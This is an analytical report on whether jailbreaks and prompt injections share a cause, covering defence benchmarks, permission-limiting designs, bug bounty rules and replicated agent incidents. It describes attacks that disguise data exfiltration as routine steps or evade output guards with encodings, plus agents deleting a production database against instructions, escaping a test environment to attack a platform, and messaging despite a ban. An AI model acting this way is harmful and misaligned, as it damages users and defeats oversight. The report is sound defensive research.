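|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 12.4% | 56.4% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 9.7% | 12.3% | 58.0% |
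| Learned role markers on every token | 60.5% | 72.9% | 67.8% |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4 removes injections first) | 51.7% | 49.8% | 70.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 51.0% | 85.9% | 80.2% |
| InstruCoT data without the written analysis | 53.5% | 60.1% | 83.5% |
| InstruCoT | 91.5% | 93.4% | 90.9% |

Meta-SecAlign raised resistance to jailbreaks from 56.4% to 80.2%, the clearest sign of transfer in these experiments. It also made direct injections less successful. The training had taught the models to resist only instructions in outside data, but the effect evidently extended to the user's own messages.

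It is less clear whether the models had become better at judging harm. Successful jailbreaks fell by roughly 40% to 70% in every subject, including financial advice and political lobbying as well as malware and fraud. A model could improve this broadly by learning to ignore instructions that look out of place, without recognising any harm. The researchers had inserted the harmful questions into user instructions, so ignoring them would probably count as resistance. Their usefulness test compared answers to ordinary requests, so it would not show whether the models also ignored harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

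InstruCoT's training data included harmful requests from the same 13 subjects as its jailbreak test, although not the same requests. Its improvement on both failures shows that a developer can train a model against both in one round, but it does not test whether a defence against one protects against the other.

Comparing the versions with and without the written analysis is more informative. Adding the analysis reduced successful direct injections from 46.5% to 8.5% and indirect ones from 39.9% to 6.6%, both drops of more than 80%. Successful jailbreaks fell by about 45%, from 16.5% to 9.1%. The analysis checks whether an instruction fits the system prompt, which is central to recognising an injection but often unnecessary for recognising a harmful request. The tests were not equally difficult, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction, but the result fits the view that recognising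 injections and recognising harmful requests need different information.

### Do the same models do well on both?

If one ability protected against both failures, models that improved at refusing harmful requests should usually improve at resisting prompt injections too. Companies report results for both in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Because the attacks and safeguards in these tests differ between companies, the most useful comparisons are between successive models from one company.

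Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both content safety and security. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the two results diverging.

| Model | Harmful requests from users | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, compared with Sonnet 4.6 | Refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably, but also more legitimate ones | More robust |
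| Mythos 5, compared with earlier models | Worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm | Best result yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan |
| Opus 5.5, compared with Opus 5 | Slightly worse on single requests, mainly about illegal substances | Similar or better on every reported test |

Opus 5.5 is the most informative case. In Anthropic's comparison of models acting as agents, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. It had become more willing to do what its user wanted, but no more vulnerable to prompt injection on the reported tests. If both failures came from a general tendency to comply, prompt injections should also have succeeded more often.

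Anthropic may have strengthened the model's training against injection at the same time, which would hide such an effect. According to the system card, Opus 5.5 is also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so its injection results don't mean it is more secure in every way. Still, the agent tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, so the contrast reflects the model itself.

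Safeguards can make comparisons between models misleading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A ranking of products by resistance to jailbreaks could therefore put the same model in two places. No published study appears to have ranked a large group of models on both content-safety and security failures with equivalent safeguards, so it is unknown how closely the two rankings would agree.

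### Limiting an agent's permissions

A developer can also limit the damage without making the model better at recognising attacks. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this with agents that held a fictional secret and had to summarise a web page. The page was written to make the agent send the secret to an outside address. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, resisted all the plainly worded attempts but leaked the secret in 40% of attempts that presented the leak as a routine technical step.

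Making the agent better at judging requests did not reliably protect the secret. A policy that banned revealing the secret in any form reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. A policy that listed specific forbidden behaviours without the general ban allowed leaks in 48.8% of attempts. An agent using SecAlign still leaked the secret 32.5% of the time.

Two restrictions on the system stopped every leak. The first allowed it to send messages only to a list of permitted destinations, which also blocks legitimate messages to new addresses. The second divided the work between a planner and a reader, so that the component that read the web page never had the secret. The divided system still completed 90% of ordinary tasks.

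CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends this idea to whole tasks. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against a security policy before each tool call.

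Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Anna the meeting time from Bob's latest email. One model writes a program that opens the email, has a second model extract the time, and sends it to Anna. If the email also contains a command to forward the inbox to a stranger, the command can't add that step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. The command might still cause the second model to extract the wrong time, which the program would then send to Anna, but the inbox would not be forwarded.

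A system that restricts the flow of data limits the damage from an injection, even if the injection completely fools the model that reads it. It offers no similar protection against a harmful answer. When a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a weapon, the request and the answer pass only between the user and the model, and the model needs no tools. Useful answers follow the same route, so a rule about data flow can't block the harmful answers without blocking the useful ones.

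Permission limits mainly protect against harmful actions, whoever requests those actions. A hidden command that changes only the wording of a summary can still succeed, because the model is allowed to send the user a summary.

Defences that require an agent to plan every step before reading outside content make some legitimate tasks harder. If a user tells an agent to carry out the requests in a manager's email, the agent can't plan every step before reading it. Someone has to decide which parts of the email may influence the plan, which again raises the question of whose instructions have authority.

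### Checking content

A content classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers for forbidden material, has almost the opposite strengths. Even if a role-play has led the chatbot to write a weapon recipe, the classifier can detect the recipe in the answer. It needs little information about who asked, because the content itself is forbidden.

A classifier has much less to detect in Willison's example of a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. Suppose an agent receives this request 1,000 times in the same words, 990 times from its user and 10 times from a stranger's email. A classifier that sees only the words has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it either misses all 10 injections or blocks the 990 legitimate requests along with them.

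A detector can do better if it is told where the text came from. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, a model asked whether the web page contained an injection caught every reworded attack and raised no false alarms. Detection is easier when, as in this experiment, the page should not contain instructions at all.

Checking an agent's outgoing messages also has limits. Rahman and Kim tried a guard that decoded the messages and searched them for the secret. It failed every time the agent used an encoding the guard did not cover. The list of permitted destinations avoided this problem because it didn't depend on reading the message.

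Strict content classifiers also inconvenience legitimate users. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. Those false alarms affect people doing permitted security work, and the wider margin does not protect a user whose agent receives an innocent-looking command from a stranger.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

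*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It found that attackers who adapted to the defence could defeat most of both kinds.

Guo and colleagues tested their trained model against 127 remote workers, who could keep revising their attacks. For each combination of model and task type, they offered a bounty, usually $510, to be split among the workers who succeeded. The table shows how often the workers made the model break a higher-ranking rule.

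| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second check on its answers | 43 | 7.1% |

The attackers made more attempts against the trained model and still succeeded less often, so the training had taught it to resist more than a list of known attacks. An automated attacker also rarely succeeded against the trained model at first, but it succeeded more often as it learned from its results. Checking the answers slowed this improvement.

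The same check had seemed of little use on fixed tests. In those tests, adding safeguards to the trained model brought small gains and a larger loss of capability, and some safeguards made the model less robust. A fixed test can therefore underestimate a safeguard as well as overestimate it.

These adaptive tests used the simple rule conflicts from the training, such as protecting a PIN, so they don't show how well the model would resist a determined user who wants forbidden advice or a stranger who plants commands for an agent. The studies by Wallace and by Chang and colleagues measured the apparent transfer to jailbreaks on collections of existing jailbreak prompts. An attacker who adapted to the new defence might remove much of its protection against jailbreaks while leaving its protection against injections intact, or the reverse.

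### Why a shared remedy does not prove a shared mechanism

PromptArmor helps against both failures, but this doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. It uses GPT-4 to inspect the input and delete suspicious instructions before the protected model reads them. In tests by Chang and colleagues, this raised resistance to jailbreaks and to both kinds of injection without changing the protected models. The researchers attribute the effect on harmful requests to GPT-4's own safety training, so GPT-4 was applying two skills, recognising harmful requests and detecting injected instructions.

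Training can similarly combine two remedies, as InstruCoT's does, though this is harder to see. The same problem can arise when the training data covers only one failure, because learning to ignore unusual prompts may help with both failures.

A defence that stops only one of the two failures doesn't show that they have different mechanisms. CaMeL can stop an agent from forwarding an inbox but can't stop a chatbot from giving a weapon recipe. This difference comes from the route the data takes, and it would exist even if both failures began with the same internal error.

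A more informative experiment would train two copies of one model, the first only on harmless conflicts between instructions and the second only on refusing harmful requests from users. Researchers would then test both copies on jailbreaks with no written policy and on planted commands that would be harmless if they came from the user. They would also count how often each copy refused legitimate work.

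Suppose one copy of a model is trained against content-safety failures and another against security failures. If each copy improved only on the failure it was trained against, a common remedy would look unlikely. The case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger if both copies improved on both failures without refusing more legitimate requests. Researchers would still have to examine the internals of both copies, because training adjusts many parts of a network at once and could have fixed two separate faults.

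## Why do different teams handle the two failures, and does the division fit the evidence?

The division is older than chatbots. Social networks and other content platforms set up trust-and-safety teams to decide what users could post. These teams write content policies, train classifiers to enforce them and measure how much harmful material gets through. Application security teams look for ways an attacker could gain access to a system, rate each flaw by severity and have engineers patch it.

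When companies began offering language models, a chatbot that gave out a weapon recipe looked like a problem for moderators, and an assistant that leaked someone's emails looked like a problem for security engineers. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, observes that security teams have historically lacked some of the skills AI safety needs, which trust and privacy teams at content platforms have.

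Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often part of features that customers want. The company keeps those features and adds protections against misuse at scale. Jailbreaks resemble abuse, since the chemistry that a model explains to a student could also help a poisoner. Prompt injection involves an attacker and a victim, as a security flaw does, but engineers can't simply patch it, because an agent has to read outside text and sometimes act on it.

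The two professions also measure success differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety work usually estimates how often something goes wrong, while security work prepares for the worst case. Suppose ordinary users trigger a failure once in a million conversations. Ten million conversations would then produce about ten harmful answers, and a moderation team might reasonably work on more common failures. But an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the failure every time, so the average rate is of little use to a security team.

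### What the bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws in a company's products. Its rules have to state which failures count and where to report them, so they show how companies divide the work.

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March 2026 to complement its existing security bounty. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single Google bounty for flaws in AI products. Microsoft covers both AI vulnerabilities and harmful content in one guide. Anthropic revised the rules of its public bounty in May 2026.

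| Company | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the safety bounty, though private campaigns cover certain harms | Safety bounty, if planted text makes a victim's agent do harm or leak data in at least half of attempts |
| Google | Feedback tool inside the product | AI bounty, if the injection causes a harmful action or a leak |
| Microsoft | Investigated if the content is in scope, with no severity rating | Severity rating based on the effect on other users |
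| Anthropic | Separate email address, plus paid programmes for invited researchers | Not mentioned in the public rules |

OpenAI treats injection by a third party as a safety problem, while Microsoft treats it as a security vulnerability. The label may matter little at OpenAI, because its safety and security bounty teams both triage reports and can move them between the two programmes.

Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to important. Its bounty program for Microsoft 365 Copilot typically pays nothing for an injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Microsoft has no such scale for harmful content and decides only whether to investigate, considering how detailed the answer was and whether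 the information was already available elsewhere.

The prompt injections that Google's AI bug bounty excludes are probably those that change only what a model says. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, next to jailbreaks, and describes the excluded problems as content-related. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker.

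Google has a practical reason for keeping content reports separate. Kotsovinos and Flynn write that the feedback tool records details such as the model version and the user's context, which the company's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and correct it through training. Other abuse reports are now handled more closely with security reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, one panel considers the abuse and security reward tables together and pays the highest amount that either allows.

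Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code but excludes problems with what its models say. The company has paid for jailbreaks through separate programmes. In 2024, it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many topics. In 2025, it raised the maximum to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

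Anthropic's public rules do not make clear where an injection belongs. They accept reports of ways to bypass the step where Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks permission to run a command, and a planted instruction might exploit one of these. But an injection that works only by persuading the model could count as a problem with the model's responses, which the bounty excludes.

The rules sort reports mainly by who is harmed and how. They usually classify an attack on another user's data or account as a vulnerability, and a harmful answer given to the person who asked for it as a content problem, even if that person worked hard to get it.

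### How three catalogues classify the attacks

Security teams also rely on public catalogues of threats, which differ in how they relate jailbreaks to prompt injections. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* as a guide to the most critical security risks in such systems. The 2025 edition defined jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection comes first in the 2026 list and that jailbreaking has no category of its own.

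MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists jailbreaking and prompt injection separately, though it describes a crafted injection as one way to cause a jailbreak. In its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST, the US standards agency, divides attacks by the attacker's position. It places jailbreaks among direct attacks by the person using the model. Indirect injection has its own category because the attacker controls only material that the model reads.

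NIST's scheme is the most useful of these for choosing a defence, because it separates a user who misuses a model from a stranger who misuses someone else's agent. OWASP puts both in one broad category. All three catalogues treat jailbreaking as an attack on a system, but the companies mostly send jailbreak reports to safety channels.

### Does intent separate safety from security?

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose dividing the field by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. They compare this to sending a message over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so the recipient can tell if noise has altered it. But an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a code computed with a secret key, so accidents and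 attacks can need different tools even when they do the same damage.

Under this definition, jailbreaks belong to security, and Lin and colleagues give deliberately bypassing safety filters as an example of a security problem. But companies usually file jailbreaks under safety, so intent does not explain how they actually divide the work. Intent is also hard to establish. As Qi and colleagues point out, some people give a model adversarial input only out of curiosity or for fun, and their prompts may be identical to a criminal's.

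Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security within one risk-management function. They argue that a security flaw exists in the software from the start and needs a quick response once someone finds it, whereas ideas of what is harmful change over time and differ between societies. They add that decisions about harm should involve more people, including ethicists and the public. But they warn that organisations will miss risks if they don't coordinate safety and security.

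The argument about timing fits ordinary software better than it fits prompt injection. Much like its tendency to give harmful answers, a model's tendency to follow planted instructions comes from training and can change with each new version.

Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage safety and security together while keeping the two aims distinct. In their framework, safety prevents a system from harming the world, and security protects the system from attackers. A jailbreak can involve both. If it produces instructions for a bomb that would never work, it may do little harm, but the model's guardrail has still failed under attack. A team that considered only the harm might ignore this failure until a more capable model gave working instructions.

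They compare AI with nuclear power, where safety and security developed under separate negotiations and rules, and where the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities share more knowledge. They also see a danger in loose terminology. If researchers ask for "AI safety" rules and assume these include security, policymakers who use the narrower meaning may leave security out.

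These positions are closer than they seem. Lin and colleagues also call for unified risk management, and the parallel structures in *Building Trust* report to one function. All three papers rely on conceptual arguments and comparisons with other industries, and none tests whether joint or separate teams catch more failures.

### Cases that cross the boundary

Suppose hidden text on a web page causes a model to include dangerous medical advice in a summary. The user asked for nothing forbidden, and no data leaked. OpenAI's rule on injection requires a harmful action or a leak, and Google appears to want such reports through its feedback tool. The tool works well when users can see what went wrong, but this user may not know that the page contained a command. A safety team might conclude that the model gives bad medical advice and retrain it on medical questions, when the actual fault was that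 it followed a command hidden in a web page.

Microsoft's guide handles this case better than most. It lists manipulating a model's output as one possible effect of an injection and assesses the resulting content separately, so a single report can count as both a security failure and a content-safety failure.

An agent that harasses someone at its user's request poses a different problem, because nobody has hijacked the agent and the victim may not be a customer of the company. Microsoft rates injection by what an attacker can do to another user, so its ratings fit this case poorly. OpenAI's safety bounty can accept a report of it, because the program covers harmful agent actions outside its listed categories if the harm is plausible and material.

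Preventing the harassment takes knowledge from both professions, because the teams have to define harassment and also decide how many messages an agent can send before a person reviews them. A content team that tests refusals only in chat may also mistakenly believe it has solved the problem, because models often use tools to carry out requests that they would refuse in conversation.

### Harm without an attacker

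Some agents do serious damage without a malicious user or a planted command. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database of live business data after the user repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this and other reported incidents offline with a system called ROGUE-AI.

In the rebuilt Replit incident, the project's tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes the data. A control version differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. If h is the harm and H is the hazard that the report blames, the hazard's effect on a model is

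τ = Pr(h when H is present) − Pr(h when H is removed)

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran them on five models. Across the models, the harm rate was 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%), so the difference, τ, is about 18 percentage points. The table shows harm rates with the hazard present.

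| Model | Untrusted instructions | Unchecked authority | Untrusted components | All without an attacker | All with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 29% | 62% | 26% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 43% | 67% | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 44% | 62% | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 32% | 49% | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 43% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

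Unchecked authority means an agent could take a drastic action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. In one such incident, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. In all five models, unchecked authority caused more harm than untrusted instructions, the category that includes prompt injection.

Untrusted components, such as add-on tools that turn out to be malicious, caused the most harm. For three of the five models, incidents with an attacker caused slightly or clearly more harm overall than incidents without one, so the comparison does not show that attackers matter less than accidents. The rates also depend on which incidents the researchers rebuilt, since differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm and differences between models only 2%.

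Public records of real incidents are consistent with the results for injection. Of 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 76 were injections. The catalogue would not include injections that nobody noticed, and attackers may come to use the demonstrated methods more widely, so security teams have good reason to prepare for them. But a company that tests its agents only against attacks will overlook failures that involve no attacker, which account for most of the harmful incidents on record.

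OWASP's ranking reflects practitioners' expectations more than incident data. According to Cyber Security News, a practitioner vote made up about 75% of the weight and AI incident data about 25%. Prompt injection came first even though relatively few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the deleted database is a safety problem because nobody attacked the agent. Yet the most direct remedy is ordinary access control, which keeps production credentials where the agent can't use them. By the same definition, a jailbreak goes to security engineers, who have no particular skill in judging whether an answer about drugs or self-harm is acceptable. Dividing teams by intent would give both cases to people poorly equipped to fix them.

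None of the five models in the replications caused harm under access controls that required a simulated user to confirm actions or used software to track where data came from. Confirmation seems to have reduced task completion, as GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

However, permissions don't fix the part of the problem that lies in the model. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had read a tool output that revealed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting. Agents in the SEAM benchmark, by contrast, often wrote down the danger and acted anyway. Warnings reduced harm in ROGUE-AI. When each tool output came with a note stating the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. With a neutral note of the same length, the five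 models caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

An incident from July 2026 also involved both permissions and the models' decisions. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, then broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Wang and colleagues reproduced the coordination with 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because another agent held the key they needed. Of those 35, 11 asked for help on a shared board. In a larger run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The researchers advise keeping such shared services out of the test environment, which is a security measure, although the models themselves decided to post.

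### How the laboratories organise this work

There is little public evidence about which teams inside the laboratories handle each failure, and most of it concerns OpenAI, which reorganised its safety work in 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that the company's safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety.

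In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams by subject. OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. In both accounts, specialists in different subjects are responsible for the work.

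These changes bring safety closer to research, but we learn little from them about prompt injection, because assessing whether a model could help someone attack computers is a different job from protecting an agent against a stranger's commands. The bounty rules are more specific about reports from outsiders, but a company could receive reports through two channels and still have one group retrain the model.

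According to Google's announcement, Kotsovinos is a vice president for privacy, safety and security, Flynn is responsible for security at Google DeepMind, and separate AI safety teams receive the content reports. These roles do not show whether the people who train Gemini to refuse harmful requests work with those who train it to ignore planted commands.

### What to combine and what to keep apart

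No company appears to have published a comparison of joint and separate teams, so the case for either depends on what the work involves.

The case for a joint team is strongest in training, whatever causes the two failures, because content-safety training and security training change the same model. One version of Guo and colleagues' model improved on both the authority score and the safety score but refused far more legitimate requests. Two teams that each watched only one of those scores would both have reported progress. Training that strengthens refusal can also make an agent easier to sabotage with a planted warning, and a content team that tests only in chat would not see this.

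Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, also benefits from shared test cases. A joint team can easily compare how an agent responds to the same command from its user and from a web page. Specialists still have to judge the results, such as a chemist who can tell whether a recipe would work or a security engineer who knows what an attacker could do with a stolen password.

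Incident reports should go to one place, because the person reporting a failure often can't identify its cause. A user who receives dangerous medical advice, for example, sees only the advice. Whoever receives the report needs the harmful text and a record of the model's inputs and the tools it could use. Bounty teams that can redirect reports, as OpenAI's can, partly provide this shared intake, but ordinary users rarely file bounty reports.

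Writing content policies and setting permissions require different expertise, whether or not the two failures come from the same fault inside the model. Writing a policy on what a model may tell someone about self-harm takes clinical and legal knowledge, and parts of the policy may differ between countries. Limiting an agent's credentials takes engineers who understand the systems it connects to.
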